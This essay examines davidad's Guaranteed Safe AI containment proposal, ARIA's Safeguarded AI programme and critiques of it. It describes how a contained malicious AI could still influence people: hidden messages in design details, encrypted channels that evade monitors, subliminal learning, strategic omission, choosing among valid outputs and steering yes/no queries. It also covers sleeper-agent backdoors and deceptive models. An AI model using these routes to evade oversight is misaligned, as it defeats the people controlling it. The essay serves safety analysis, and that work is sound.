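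Suppose an AI writes a mathematical proof, and the agreed goal is to find out whether the theorem is true. A proof checker can settle that and report one word. The rule allows people to learn the answer, but it doesn't allow a mathematician to spend a month studying the proof and absorbing whatever ideas and emphasis the AI put into it. Most mathematicians would be dissatisfied with this restriction, because they usually read proofs to understand why a theorem is true.

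An antidepressant designed by an AI is meant to change patients' mental states. If the agreed goal is to relieve depression, the rule permits this influence because it comes from achieving the goal. But people then have to specify which changes of mood they want and exclude the others. A drug that relieved depression and also made patients unusually trusting would break the strict rule, but somebody would have to think of testing for trust. This is again the problem of specifying mental harm, but it is milder here because doctors can try a drug on a few hundred people before millions take it, and a drug can't adapt to each patient's weaknesses as a conversation can.

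### Isolation and human approval

The restriction concerns what happens in people's minds, so it differs from isolation, which means cutting a system off from networks and the physical world. An AI in a sealed room with a screen and a keyboard is well isolated but free to talk to its operator. The grid controller talks to no one, but it is not isolated, because it acts on the outside world all day.

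Isolation is nevertheless the main way to enforce the restriction, and there is some evidence that it works. Ammann's May 2026 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Davidad calls boxing "the easy part" and thinks it is harder to get useful work out of a system that nobody can safely talk to. He expects that containers could hold a superintelligence for at least another 20 or 30 years, although the highest level of security on the scale he uses is still out of reach.

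Having a person approve every output, another familiar safeguard, works against the restriction, because the approver has to read the output, which gives the AI a direct path to their mind. Davidad would instead have people approve the specification before the AI produces anything, and a machine would then compare the output with it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagined large teams signing off small pieces of a specification, much as three people at a big software company might review each change to its code.

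The scheme uses AI assistants, which davidad expected to be about as capable as those of January 2025, to help people draft the specification. The assistants could also search for outcomes that satisfy the draft but that people would find distressing, and show them to the reviewers. So the scheme does include AIs that talk to people, and it depends on their being too weak to manipulate anyone. The models people consult have become far more capable since then, and the rule includes no test for when an assistant has become too persuasive to use.

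### Oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. It can affect the world only through people who read its answers, which is nearly the reverse of what davidad proposed. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that even perfectly isolating an oracle leaves this channel open. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to release it, with surprising success.

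Their remedy, the counterfactual oracle, gives the system no reason to manipulate its readers. When the oracle has answered, a random event with a small probability decides what happens next. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with no reward, and only then read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs, in which case nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

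R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors reacted to published predictions, so a company's actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 with no prediction would earn 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would learn to predict 10.5, because publishing that number would make it correct (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5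 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, the profit the company would earn if no prediction were published.

The design removed the incentive to inflate the company's profits, but publishing the prediction still raised them from 6 to 7.8. Under davidad's rule, investors would never see the prediction. The two approaches suit different jobs. If people want to know about future dangers, someone has to read the prediction and ideally act on it so that it turns out to be wrong.

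In practice, the counterfactual oracle can also answer only questions whose answers can be scored automatically. To ask it whether a treatment works, people would have to try the treatment after its answer is erased. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting an oracle to a short list of answers, which limits how much information it can pass to people.

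### Removing the motive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take the idea of removing incentives further in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it's hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it on purpose. They want an agent that has no reason to change the delicate part, though it may still do so by accident.

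Their method depends on tracing causal paths. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The solar robots have such a path through the owners' opinions, because persuading an owner leads to another finished roof. To remove it, the designers score each action as if opinions had developed as they would under some harmless default action. If an owner would have said no under the default, the robot gets no credit for a roof it obtained by changing her mind.

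Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent is scored as if the person were still on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the modified agent takes the short path. That may seem callous, but it shows that the agent still responds to whether the path is actually clear.

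They also tried the method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see. An ordinary system gradually shifted users towards more predictable tastes, because these earned it more clicks. With the modified objective, tastes still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. Even a system that chose articles at random changed users' tastes somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster, since it kept showing users the same topics.

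Removing the motive is therefore enough only if accidental influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say that it seems hard to prove. Stability may be a fair assumption for political opinions, which already withstand pressure from many directions, but it fails if the articles that most interest someone also happen to radicalise them.

Davidad's rule closes the direct channel, but a system with a motive to manipulate people can look for another route. The modified objective removes that motive, but because it leaves the direct channel open, a chatbot trained this way could still mislead people unintentionally. There is no obvious reason not to use both. But the modified objective only describes what training rewards, and people worry most about systems that come out of training with some other goal.

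### Only the proved artefact leaves

The proposal has become more concrete since 2024. In the 2026 interview, davidad compared unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a well-engineered vessel. In this version, a powerful AI works in a container and writes software, possibly including small neural networks that each do one job. It must also prove that the software meets the agreed criteria. If the proof passes, people take the software out and use it, while the powerful AI stays in the container.

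Verified hardware and a verified operating system are supposed to stop information leaking out of the container, where it might influence someone, and leaking in, where it might tell the AI about the people outside. The proof stays inside too, because there are many ways to write a valid proof and an AI could hide a message in its choice among them, as Davidad explained in the Future of Life Institute interview. If people don't trust the proof checker in the container, they could send encrypted copies of the proof to five other computing centres, which would check it with different programs and then destroy it. Where possible, he would also require the problem to have only one correct answer, so that the AI can't choose between answers.

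Unlike most outputs, a small network keeps making decisions after it leaves containment. A network that runs the grid's battery might make thousands a day, but each is only a number of megawatts, and the network can't communicate in words. Even if the contained AI had learned a great deal about psychology, the battery controller would have no use for it. This narrowness is an advantage over deploying the large model itself. It also makes the proof feasible, because people can describe what a battery controller should do.

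The same approach can apply to machines that make physical things. Davidad's example is a factory where robots make protective masks. The proof would show only that the robots can make masks and can't make drones. Nobody would have to prove that the masks will make the world safer, or predict how people will feel about them.

### ARIA changes direction

The largest attempt to develop this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme. Davidad started it and is now its technical adviser, and Ammann directs it. In his original thesis, which Ammann has since replaced, Davidad aimed for a worldwide scientific consensus that people could use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He hoped to show that this could capture more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI while researchers spent up to 15 years making the world ready for the rest. This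 resembles the 2024 restriction, but the thesis covered all kinds of harm, not just influence on minds.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that davidad had been about to choose a team to train specialised AI for the programme, but thought it more likely than not that he would choose nobody, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. When the agency's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped, he quickly agreed to stop. This freed the £18 million that ARIA moved into its tools. As a first demonstration of the tools, he suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

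ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA explained that the applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Companies were already letting the public talk to the kind of system that the programme had hoped to keep behind a gatekeeper.

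The May 2026 thesis says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The new tools are also designed for much more contact between people and AI than davidad's container allows. They are meant to help people and AI agents write specifications together, and to store proofs, including failed attempts, so that others can inspect and build on them. This makes sense for producing secure software, but the contact would give a system trying to influence its users many opportunities to do so. Ammann's list of open questions includes how much the approach depends on the AI agents being well aligned.

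ARIA has therefore kept the requirement that an AI's work come with a proof, but is no longer trying to establish that nothing else should leave the system.

### Davidad changes his mind

Davidad no longer expects the world to adopt anything like the restriction, and he is much less worried about what will happen without it. In the 2026 interview, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at under 5%, down from 70-something percent in 2022.

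Part of the change is political. He still thinks the method is technically feasible. When the interviewer asked whether a world that was really trying to survive would keep superintelligence in a box and let it answer only narrow questions, he replied, "Exactly, yes." But he thinks governments and companies now have too little reason to hold back. He cites a Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on foreign chip-making machines, which makes it harder for either side to rely on an agreement to slow down. He now wants to use the tools instead to let well-aligned AIs prove things to one another and form a coalition against rogue ones.

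The rest of the change concerns the models. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, davidad says that an AI could in principle be strategically brilliant and morally blind. But in practice, he thinks the most efficient way to make a capable AI involves teaching it nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had believed. Alfour replies that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered what it means to be good. In *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue with Vals, davidad says it's unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

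Davidad has some experimental evidence. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it praise Hitler, which suggests that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale. He infers that training on good behaviour should move a model towards the good end. But most of his confidence comes from talking to each new model and judging whether it's becoming wise. He thought OpenAI's o3 was "a pathological liar", saw promise in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and considered Opus 4.7 and 4.8 a step backwards before progress resumed with Fable 5. He admits he can't pass this evidence on, and tells listeners not to change their minds just because he is convinced.

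Some people who admired davidad's earlier work were puzzled by his recent writing. Vendrov wrote in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that davidad understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone, but found his recent writing "quite strange and under-discussed".

None of this refutes the restriction. It was always meant to last only until someone solved value alignment, and davidad now thinks ordinary training is on course to do so. If he's right, the restriction will no longer be needed, but if he's wrong, the original argument for it is as strong as it was in 2024, and the companies are ignoring it. His change of view isn't evidence about whether the restriction would have worked, because he changed his mind about how dangerous the models are and whether anyone would agree to contain them.

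However, his evidence comes through the same channel that the rule would close. He recommends that people spend about $50 on access to several models, ask one what it would like in its own instructions, and stay curious and friendly for a dozen turns. A wise model would probably make a good impression in this conversation, but so would a manipulative one that was good at seeming wise. Fable 5, which wrote the interview's introduction at the host's request, described the same problem there. It wrote that one would expect it to agree with davidad whether models have learned something real about goodness or have only learned what people find wise.

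## How harm can pass through indirect channels

Suppose every company adopted davidad's 2024 rule and nobody talked to the most capable AI systems any more. People would still use the power plans, drugs and programs that those systems designed. Collman's objection, that a malicious system could still manipulate people through such products, amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The rule leaves open some paths from the AI to people.
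2. A capable, malicious system can choose among several outputs that would all pass the check.
3. Some of those outputs may cause harm that the specification doesn't mention.
4. Blocking one way of causing such harm doesn't show that there are no others.

If the premises are true, the rule alone guarantees nothing. Harm may still be unlikely, but the rule doesn't exclude it.

The rarity of harmful outputs gives good protection against accidents but almost no protection against a capable system that aims to do harm. Suppose a million bridge designs would pass the check and one of them would do serious harm. A system without harmful aims would pick that design about one time in a million, but a system that aims to do harm and can identify the design would pick it every time.

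Defenders of GS AI accept the first premise, and davidad's own worry about hidden messages depends on the second. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes addressing the second by requiring a proof that only one output meets the specification. On the third premise, Ammann concedes that a written specification can still fail to capture what people mean, but thinks AI tools could help people find what is missing.

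The fourth premise is the most interesting to dispute. A limit on how much information an output can carry applies to every hidden message, including kinds that nobody has thought of, so defenders don't always have to block mechanisms one at a time. But it doesn't prevent harm that needs no message, such as a coating that poisons the soil. Collman asked what assurance people would have against other mechanisms once they had dealt with hidden messages, and nobody in that discussion offered any.

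The argument also assumes that the AI can predict how its outputs will affect people. This is reasonable for today's general-purpose models, which have learned from a great deal of writing about human psychology. A system that had learned only mathematics would be less able to make such predictions.

### Messages in unimportant details

Most designs contain details that their specifications leave open, and an AI could use these to send a message. If a bridge has 300 bolts, and each could face either way without affecting the bridge's strength, their positions can carry 300 bits of information, enough for about 60 letters. The message has no effect until somebody reads it. Pedestrians would never notice the bolts, but an accomplice or another AI system might know where to look. The AI could also put a slogan in the railings, which pedestrians could read without decoding.

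A better specification can remove much of this freedom. Engineers can require all the bolts to face the same way, or use a simple program of their own to set every detail that doesn't matter. Details that matter a little are harder to deal with. Making a beam a millimetre thicker slightly changes the bridge's strength and cost, so the AI may have a legitimate reason for the choice, but the same choice can also carry part of a message.

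Messages could also leave by a route that the gatekeeper never checks. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* pointed out that an AI might vary how quickly it answers questions or how much energy it uses on them. The commenter also worried that a system could arrange its internal activity to influence the safety researchers who study it. Operators can deal with timing by releasing every answer after a fixed delay. Protecting the researchers is harder, since they can't inspect the system without looking at something it produced.

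### Subliminal learning

One AI can influence another through data that appears meaningless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw away any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second model, the "student", on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned animals. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

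*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Students were trained on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that had a preference for cats. They named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all of their weights, and 87% of the time when it could change only a very small add-on, called a rank-1 adapter. Restricting what a student could change made the hidden influence much stronger. This illustrates Collman's fourth premise, because a sensible precaution against one problem had the opposite effect.

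The trait was also easy to miss. When asked to name their favourite animal in one word, many students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, but they mentioned the teacher's animal when responding to everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story."

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Telling the teacher to love owls pushes its activity in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to write the same numbers pushes its activity the same way. The student started as a copy of the same model, so that direction makes it love owls too. None of this shows that a person who reads the numbers will start to love owls.

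Other models represent owls differently, so the direction has little meaning in them. Blank and colleagues showed this with two models from different developers. Pushing a model in its own direction for a trait helped it predict numbers it had written under that trait, but didn't reliably help it predict the other model's numbers and sometimes made those predictions worse. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise describes the original finding as holding when teacher and student share a base model. A human reader shares no base model with an AI, and doesn't learn by adjusting billions of weights to reproduce thousands of lists of numbers.

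Even between copies of one model, the influence can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always using the same standard opening instruction. When asked about its preferences, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with that instruction but only 13% without it, not far above the 9% from before training. Nief, Fu and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on adapters, such as LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that training without adapters can also produce it, given far more data.

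A related effect, "phantom transfer", does pass between different models. The teacher model answers ordinary requests in words, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the thing the teacher favours. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often still find traces of the preference in the remaining text. Such text could presumably influence human readers too, in the same way as other slanted writing.

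Subliminal learning matters for GS AI mainly because one AI's output may be used to train another. If developers trained a chatbot on a contained system's work, and both had the same base model, a trait could pass into the chatbot and affect everyone who talked to it. Checking the work against a specification could hardly detect this, since the numbers that carry the trait look harmless. A separate rule against training related models on such outputs would protect people better.

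### Leaving things out

Collman gave strategic omission as an example of another mechanism. Davidad had hoped that penalising complicated outputs would discourage hidden messages, but leaving something out usually makes an output simpler.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies the ways language models deceive. It distinguishes fabrication from omission and from true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. A checker that tests whether each statement is true would catch only fabrication.

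An AI that never writes to anyone can still cause harm by leaving things out. Suppose a company asks for battery materials that meet certain limits on cost, weight and toxicity. The AI returns eight that do, but leaves out a ninth that is just as good and would have freed the company from depending on a single country for its metals. A check of the results doesn't catch the omission, because it examines only the materials on the list.

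A better specification can require the list to be complete. If the candidates are 50,000 known compounds and a program can test one per second, the verifier can confirm in about 14 hours that nothing is missing. But if the task is to invent new compounds, the verifier has no full list to compare against, and nobody can prove that the AI didn't find a better one and withhold it.

An AI can influence even experts by withholding predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each clinician assessed three cases alone and then six with AI input. One group saw all of the AI's predictions, while the AI withheld some from the other group. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from trusting wrong ones, but it also increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses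 something that is there. The designers withheld predictions to help clinicians, but a harmful system could choose which ones to withhold so that clinicians miss something, without making any false predictions.

Summaries leave things out by design. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. About 22% of the summaries had a different tone from the original, for example neutral where the original was positive. The models were small or old even then, another AI model judged the tone, and the experiment didn't measure whether readers changed their minds. Still, it shows how often a summary's tone can change when nobody intends it to, which would make deliberate slanting hard to distinguish from accidental changes.

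### Influence without argument

An AI can also change people's opinions without openly trying to persuade them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

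Mor Naaman, one of those researchers, and his team published a larger study in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers also warned people about the bias, either before or after the task, but Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

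*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, though its evidence doesn't establish cause. The AI's suggestions arrive while people are still working out what to say, so they react to the AI's ideas. They then express those ideas in terms of their own experience, and by then the ideas feel like their own.

Warnings do seem to work in some other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that people picked up less of an AI's bias after being warned that it made mistakes. One experiment compared three groups, who learned how often the AI was wrong, how often it was right, or neither.

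Even a one-word judgement from an AI can change people's answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had made biased, with no reasons given. People changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and 0.3% of the time when it matched. Much of this may have been sensible, since they knew only that the AI had been trained for the task, and it is reasonable to consider a specialist's view.

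In all of these experiments the AI's words or judgements reached people directly, so davidad's rule would keep the most capable systems out of such tools. The results count against a weaker rule that would let an AI talk to people as long as it didn't argue with them, and against relying on people to notice when something is influencing them. They don't show that a bridge or a battery can change anyone's politics. The experiment with faces is the most relevant to GS AI, because a single bare answer is about the least a gatekeeper could let through to a person.

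### Choosing among valid designs

Suppose a city asks an AI where to build 12 clinics so that every resident lives within 20 minutes of one. Thousands of arrangements might meet this specification. The AI could pick one that puts most of the clinics in districts where the mayor needs votes, and so affect the next election without writing any text. Every clinic would be useful, and inspectors could find no fault in the plan.

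The city could reduce this freedom by agreeing beforehand on how to rank the valid arrangements, for instance by average journey time. If one arrangement ranks above all the others, the AI has no choice left. That arrangement will still please some districts more than others and may still affect the election, but the AI won't have chosen it for that reason.

This makes the verifier's work harder. It can check that everyone lives within 20 minutes of a clinic by looking only at the proposed arrangement, but to prove that no other arrangement has a shorter average journey, it has to rule out every alternative. The city also has to agree on the ranking, and if the AI helps choose it, the AI may regain the influence it lost.

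### Physical effects on the mind

A product can change how people think by affecting their bodies, even if it carries no message. The commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who worried about timing also made this point, using drugs and diseases as examples. The commenter concluded that the physical environment would need separate safety checks.

An AI might design street lamps that meet every requirement for brightness, cost and energy use but keep some residents awake. After a year of bad sleep, those people would be more irritable and worse at making decisions. The design would look the same whether or not the AI had intended the harm.

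Specifications can cover physical effects more easily than persuasion because people can measure the causes. For example, a town can limit how much light of each colour reaches bedroom windows. But it is hard to know which causes to include. Lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking but also damaged children's brains, and leaded petrol would have met a specification that covered only engine performance. Designers could permit only materials with a long record of safe use, which would exclude most unknown dangers but also most new materials.

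### Growing dependence

People can also come to depend on a system because its work is good. Suppose the grid controller runs perfectly for 15 years. The engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand retire, and nobody trains replacements. Then, on some evenings, the controller returns no plan, and the operators discover that it returns one if they relax the specification a little. They are under great pressure to do so, since the alternative is a blackout. This can happen even though the controller has never sent them a message and every plan it has produced has passed the check.

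No specification for a single plan can prevent this, because the harm comes from thousands of acceptable plans together. The operators could make a rule for themselves, such as running the grid without the AI for one week every year. But the gatekeeper couldn't tell from a plan whether they were following the rule, and a company might well drop it because it would cost money every year to prevent something that had never happened. The harm doesn't require malice either, since the operators would be in almost as much trouble if the controller simply failed after 15 years.

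### Unforeseen help and unforeseen harm

In an aside, Collman doubted more broadly that a system could help people in ways they hadn't considered and also be unable to produce harmful outputs, since allowing that kind of help seemed to him to allow harm they hadn't foreseen. He added that he didn't mean this as a criticism of the whole approach.

This isn't true of every specification. Suppose people want a program that sorts lists, and the specification requires it to return the same items in ascending order, finish within a second, and touch nothing else on the computer. An AI could find a sorting method that no one had imagined, perhaps one far better than existing methods, and the specification would still control the program's effects. If a proof covers everything the program can do to its surroundings, an unfamiliar method is no more dangerous than a familiar one.

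The claim is much more convincing for open-ended tasks. If people ask an AI to make a town healthier, they want it to think of things they haven't, such as moving a bus stop so that lonely residents meet one another. They can't list the acceptable effects beforehand, because the most valuable ones may be those nobody would have listed. A gatekeeper that allows such plans has to accept unlisted effects. To separate the good effects from the bad, it would need a general test of what is good for people, which brings back the problem of ambitious value alignment.

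A person could give a trading program £10,000 and no ability to borrow. The program might make money in a way nobody foresaw, but it can't lose more than £10,000 of its owner's money, whatever strategy it uses. This specification limits the owner's unforeseen losses without limiting unforeseen gains, but it doesn't limit the harm the trades could do to other people.

Collman's claim therefore depends on whether people want new methods or new kinds of effect. The sorting program, the battery controller and davidad's other examples mostly need new methods. A system that could improve a town or a school in ways nobody had considered would need freedom to produce new kinds of effect, and people can't give it that freedom and still guarantee its safety until they can specify what they value.

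### One layer of protection

The best reply to Collman is that the rule is worth having if it removes the easiest way to manipulate people, because that lowers the risk even though other ways remain. Ammann says that GS AI itself belongs in a portfolio of methods and isn't a complete answer to the risks of AI.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved the sponsored books towards the top. The others talked to one of five leading AI models, which promoted the sponsored books in different ways.

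| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Higher position in search results | 22.4% |
| First position in the chat's recommendations, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Active persuasion by the AI | 61.2% |
| Active persuasion, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Active persuasion that the AI tried to conceal | 40.7% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Active persuasion raised this by 41 percentage points, while putting the sponsored books first in the chat raised it by only about 7. Without active persuasion, the AI therefore lost roughly five sixths of its influence. An AI that tried to hide its purpose persuaded fewer people than one that didn't, but it still persuaded many.

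The comparison probably makes the rule look somewhat safer than it is. The sponsored books were a random selection in a fixed position, whereas a malicious system could offer the options most likely to advance its goal. On the other hand, the AI in the chat could respond to what each person asked for. A system that produces only designs gets no such feedback from the people it is trying to influence, which makes manipulation harder. Choosing a free book is also a minor decision, and people may guard their more important beliefs more carefully.

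The rule adds less to other protections if they tend to miss the same attempts at manipulation. Suppose the rule stops nine attempts in ten, and expert inspection of the designs also stops nine in ten. If the failures are independent, only one attempt in 100 gets through both. But the attempts that survive the rule may be the ones that look most like ordinary engineering, which inspectors are also likely to miss. In the worst case, one in ten still gets through. A malicious system would look for attempts that get past both, so it isn't safe to multiply the failure rates as if the layers were independent.

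A researcher in the discussion under Ammann's post argued that GS AI has an advantage over most other layers because its proofs confine the possible errors to two gaps, one between the model and the world and one between the specification and what people want. This shows people where to look, but all the mechanisms of indirect harm fit inside those two gaps. Collman supported further experiments on hidden messages, including the one that davidad wanted to fund, but thought a good result would justify only the more modest label "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe."

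## Limiting the information an AI's answers can carry

An AI can hide a message in a bridge design only if several designs would pass the check and it can choose among them. Davidad has proposed both training the AI not to misuse this choice and removing the choice by writing a specification that only one design satisfies. Training is the weaker protection, because the AI could still hide a message if the training failed.

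### Training the AI to choose fairly

In the 2024 discussion, davidad suggested fine-tuning the AI with a GFlowNet objective. A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, learns to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its score. If three valid bridge designs score 4, 2 and 2, the network should produce them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. Ordinary reward training would push it towards always producing the design that scores 4.

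Davidad expected this to penalise complicated designs, so that the AI would rarely add pointless detail. He also expected it to penalise strongly favouring some designs over others that were equally complicated. If an AI followed the objective exactly, the scores alone would determine how often it produced each design, so its own aims would make no difference.

The effect of the complexity penalty depends on how steep it is. Suppose the score halves for each extra bit needed to describe a design, and the bridge again has 300 bolts that can each face either way. A design whose bolts spell out a message takes about 300 more bits to describe than one with all the bolts facing up, so its score is 2³⁰⁰ times lower. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, and together they score about as much as the uniform design. An honest AI would therefore produce a random-looking pattern about half the time,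 so such a pattern would not be grounds for suspicion.

A malicious AI could exploit this by encrypting its message. If it flipped each bit according to a list of coin tosses that an accomplice also has, the result would look exactly like a fair choice. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that capable AI systems can build hidden channels that a passive monitor can't practically detect, if the sender and receiver share enough knowledge or randomness. Fair sampling therefore works better against slogans in the railings than against signals between machines, because pedestrians don't have the list of coin tosses.

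A steeper penalty would make random-looking patterns very rare. If the score fell to a quarter with each extra bit, the combined score of all the patterns would be 2³⁰⁰ times smaller than the tidy design's score. But the penalty would also discourage useful complexity. In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, davidad contrasted scientific theories, which he expects to be simple, with the best engineering designs, such as a graphics chip with billions of components.

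Collman had raised a more general doubt about whether reducing any one simple quantity always makes a system safer. The shortest description of a bridge, for example, might leave out the spare cables that keep it standing when one snaps. He accepted that reducing some quantities to an extreme would guarantee safety, but expected that the system would then do nothing useful. He also thought that manipulating people indirectly without adding much complexity was probably very hard, but that systems at ASL-4 or above could do many very hard things.

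The AI might also follow the objective during training and abandon it later. Davidad wanted to fund an experiment by the end of 2025 modelled on the "sleeper agents" research. In that research, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted hidden bad behaviour in language models and found that standard safety training didn't remove it. Davidad's version would presumably have involved planting a habit of hiding messages, then checking whether GFlowNet training removed it.

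Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so Davidad's prediction that training would reduce the risk to an acceptable level remains untested. In April 2025, the programme that Ammann now directs invited bids for an £18 million machine-learning organisation, which would have been a natural place to run the experiment. Hidden messages weren't among the call's four technical objectives, which were modelling the world, reasoning coherently about it, verifying safety and training policies. By late November 2025, ARIA had stopped the selection without choosing a team. Ammann's May 2026 thesis mentions neither GFlowNets nor the experiment.

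### Counting the choices

If *k* different answers would pass the check, the AI's choice among them can carry up to log₂ *k* bits of information. The AI can also decline to answer, which raises the limit to log₂(*k* + 1) bits.

| What the AI can choose | Possible messages | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to give the only valid answer or decline | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 1,024 valid designs | 1,024 | 10 bits |
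| How to set 1,000 details that can each go either way | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| Which of 100 tasks to decline, when each has only one valid answer | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

A thousand bits can encode about 200 letters, or two or three sentences. The limits in the table apply to any code the AI might use, including one that no person has thought of.

### Proving that there is only one answer

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that the AI should prove both that its answer meets the specification and that no other answer does. The AI can then only give that answer or decline to answer, which limits its "causal power" to at most one bit.

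Suppose, for example, that two identical gas units must together supply exactly 300 megawatts, and that each unit's output must be a whole number. The AI can set the first unit to anything from 0 to 300, so it has 301 choices, which can carry about 8.2 bits. The engineers then add a rule that the squares of the two outputs must have the smallest possible sum. If the first unit supplies *x* megawatts, the sum is

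*x*² + (300 − *x*)² = 2(*x* − 150)² + 45,000.

The squared term is never negative and is zero only when *x* is 150, so the only valid plan is to run both units at 150 megawatts. The proof covers all 301 possibilities without checking them one by one.

Proving uniqueness is often much harder. Suppose the city that wants 12 clinics has 60 possible sites. A brute-force proof that one arrangement gives the shortest average journey would have to check about 1.4 trillion arrangements, which would take 16 days at a million per second. With 24 clinics and 120 sites, it would take more than 300 billion years at the same rate. A clever proof can sometimes avoid the search, but there is no guarantee of finding one.

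One way to limit the information in an AI's answers is to ask only yes-or-no questions. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a setup in which an AI tries to prove a theorem that people have chosen. A checker reports whether the proof is valid, which takes one bit, and then discards the proof. The same method works for any problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer if it receives the right evidence.

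Engineers could try to obtain a whole design this way by asking whether any valid design has its first detail set to A, then asking about the next detail, and so on for 1,000 details. But the AI can withhold the evidence for a true "yes", in which case the engineers would set that detail to B. By doing this at the right moments, the AI could steer them to any valid design, even though each reply carries only one bit.

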